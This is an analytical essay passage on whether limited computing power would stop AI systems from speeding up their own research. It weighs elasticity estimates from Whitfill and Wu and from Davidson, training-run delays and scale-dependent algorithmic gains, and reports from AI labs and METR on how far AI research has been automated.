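In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing per researcher, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, researchers and computing are substitutes, and plentiful AI labour could make up for a shortage of chips. When it is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips sets a maximum speed for research no matter how many AIs work on it.

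Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024, with estimates of its staff, pay, computing and chip rental prices. The elasticity was 2.58 when they compared researchers with the raw amount of computing, and −0.10 when they compared researchers with the number of experiments close in size to the company's largest models. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

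The same history can support opposite conclusions because computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, while leading models grew so fast that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Companies used more computing per researcher over this period. In the first analysis, that looks like companies replacing researchers with computing as it became cheaper. In the second, companies spent more on experiments even as the price rose, which suggests that they could not do without them.

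Whitfill and Wu warn that it is not obvious which analysis is right. The data for the second are especially weak. They had a reported ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, and assumed the same ratio, 1 to 3, for every company in every year. Research computing in their data is therefore just training computing divided by three, and the second analysis uses training computing to help explain it, so the close fit is partly a result of the assumption. The same assumption weakens the first analysis, but less. Because the data cover only four companies, neither result is strong evidence.

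Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, endless acceleration would require improvements to become easier to find as software gets better. If improvements did get easier to find, a constant number of human researchers would be enough for an explosion, which they think is fairly implausible.

Davidson takes up the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had borrowed an elasticity of 0.7 from studies of American manufacturing and concluded that an explosion would die out before software became even ten times as efficient. If researchers and computing start out equally important, the standard formula gives a maximum speed of

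2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times the present pace

where *σ* is the elasticity. The formula also implies that *a* falls as AI labour becomes more plentiful, so that *r* has to be higher and higher for progress to keep accelerating:

| Elasticity | Maximum speed of progress | *r* needed for acceleration once AI labour has grown 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,001 |
| 0.71 | 6 times | 17 |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 5 |
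| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 3 |

The last column can be compared with Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4, before they lowered it to account for fixed hardware. The column assumes that experiments don't come to need less compute.

Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of workers to equipment usually changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would be six times faster if every researcher in the company were as good as its best instead of its middling ones. He also considers a maximum speed below ten times the present pace implausible, because an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could catch mistakes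 before an experiment starts, stop failing experiments early and think of better ideas to test.

Davidson's strongest reply is that better algorithms let experiments use less compute, so the same number of chips can run more of them. A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. He responds that the world can run far fewer of these than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

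This is good evidence that such experiments aren't absolutely necessary, but weaker evidence that fixed hardware would hardly matter. The number of researchers rose steeply over the same ten years, which may have made up for the missing experiments. Growing training runs also increased the benefit of methods already discovered. Neither explanation requires *a* to be close to 1.

Davidson settles on an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. Shortages of computing power would then slow progress only a little at first, but a lot later. Even at 0.83, however, the table shows that progress could still be much faster than today's when it stopped accelerating. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. This is lower than the 30 to 60 per cent he gave earlier with Eth, but that forecast's definition of an explosion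 did not require a gain of any particular size.

### Waiting for the next model to train

Even with enough chips for experiments, developers usually have to train a new model with a new learning algorithm before anyone benefits from it, as Cannell argued. Large training runs can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next run. If methods become 30 times as efficient, for example, the developer could train a model in a third of the time and still have ten times the effective compute.

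If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, any number of runs will fit into 20 months. At 75 per cent, they will fit into eight months. Davidson estimated separately that retraining would make getting from automated research to strongly superhuman AI take between one and three times as long. On these assumptions, training delays an explosion but does not prevent it. However, efficiency gains used to shorten runs cannot also be used to improve models, so *r* has to be high enough to allow for both.

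### How much scale-dependent gains inflate the estimates

Some innovations help more as training runs grow, so *r* could look higher than it would be on fixed hardware. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that a software-only explosion is unlikely, or would at least be quite slow.

Davidson agrees that such innovations count against an explosion, but expects the effect to be small. He has heard rumours that companies' methods become ten times as efficient each year. He guesses that these figures come from comparing new methods with ones only a few months old, so training runs have had little time to grow. Both methods would then already include any earlier innovation, such as the transformer, and the comparison would not measure its effect.

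This is a good answer if he is right about how the companies measure progress, but he is guessing. It also doesn't fix the published estimates, many of which compare methods over several years. Even a small correction can matter when *r* is near the threshold. In his example of an imaginary company, the yearly gain falls from a factor of 3.3 to 2.5 once compute stays fixed, a reduction of about a quarter on a logarithmic scale. This would lower an *r* of 1.2 to 0.9, so progress would slow down instead of speeding up. If the company measured every three months instead, the correction should be smaller.

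Frequent measurement does not solve another problem. Each time training runs grew, researchers could look for methods that work only at the new scale, where nobody had searched before. Eth and Davidson suggest that researchers may have been picking the easiest improvements at each scale in turn. With hardware fixed, they would have to keep searching at the same scale, and *r* could fall faster than any historical estimate implies. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more neutral, saying that such methods can support a plausible argument for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

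### What the companies have seen so far

AI already does much of the work in AI research, so some feedback should be visible by now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that AI agents at OpenAI do three days' work for every day of work by the human researchers.

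Such figures are a poor guide to the pace of research as a whole. If writing code takes 30 per cent of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still takes 70 per cent as long as before, so it is only about 1.4 times as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and that its researchers write code faster and run more experiments. But people still choose the research priorities and judge the results, and OpenAI does not expect overall progress to speed up as much as coding and experimentation.

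These early figures cannot settle the argument about chips, because the growth model gives similar results for the present whether the elasticity is high or low. Suppose an agent's day of work is worth as much as a person's, so that OpenAI now has four times as much research labour as it would have without AI. If labour and computing were equally important at the start, research should be about 2.3 times as fast at Whitfill and Wu's higher elasticity of 2.58, and about 1.8 times as fast at the manufacturing figure of roughly 0.7. There would be no speed-up only if the elasticity were near zero. With a million times as much labour, the results for 2.58 and 0.7 would differ enormously.

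Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that people remain involved even where AI automates parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more computing and investment.

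About seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, not AI that does the research alone.

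Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research to keep up a steady pace, and AI may be supplying the additional research. AI would then be a major factor in progress without accelerating it. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. The report is better evidence about speed because it compares progress with a trend. Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no figure, and a faster release schedule need not mean faster improvement. But the report cannot show how fast progress would have been without AI. And because Google's computing power was growing, neither statement shows what would happen on fixed hardware.

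Other measurements show AI's abilities growing very quickly. One is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) reports that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks with checkable answers.

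This trend makes an automated AI researcher look much closer, but it does not measure *r*. A model that can finish tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as efficient or twice as useful in research. The trend reflects both better algorithms and more computing, and it does not show how much of either came from AI's own work. A constant doubling time also means steady exponential growth, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the doubling time would shorten without new chips. The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 does look like acceleration, but its causes are just as hard to separate.

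A controlled experiment would be better, but the most direct kind has become difficult to run. In the first half of 2025, METR gave experienced programmers real tasks with and without AI tools, and found that the tools made them about 20 per cent slower. That result is now far out of date, and METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR does not trust the new results. More programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the experiment probably lost people whom AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. And it could not reliably measure how much time people spent on a task when they had several agents working at once.

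Even a successful trial of that kind would measure the speed of programmers, but the dispute is about research on fixed hardware. An AI company could test that more directly by giving several research teams equal numbers of chips but very different numbers of AI agents. After some months, it could compare the efficiency of the methods they had found, using the same training compute for each. If a team with ten times as much AI labour made progress twice as fast, *a* would be about 0.3, and *r* would have to be above 3.3 for an explosion. Repeating the test with more agents would show whether *a* was falling.
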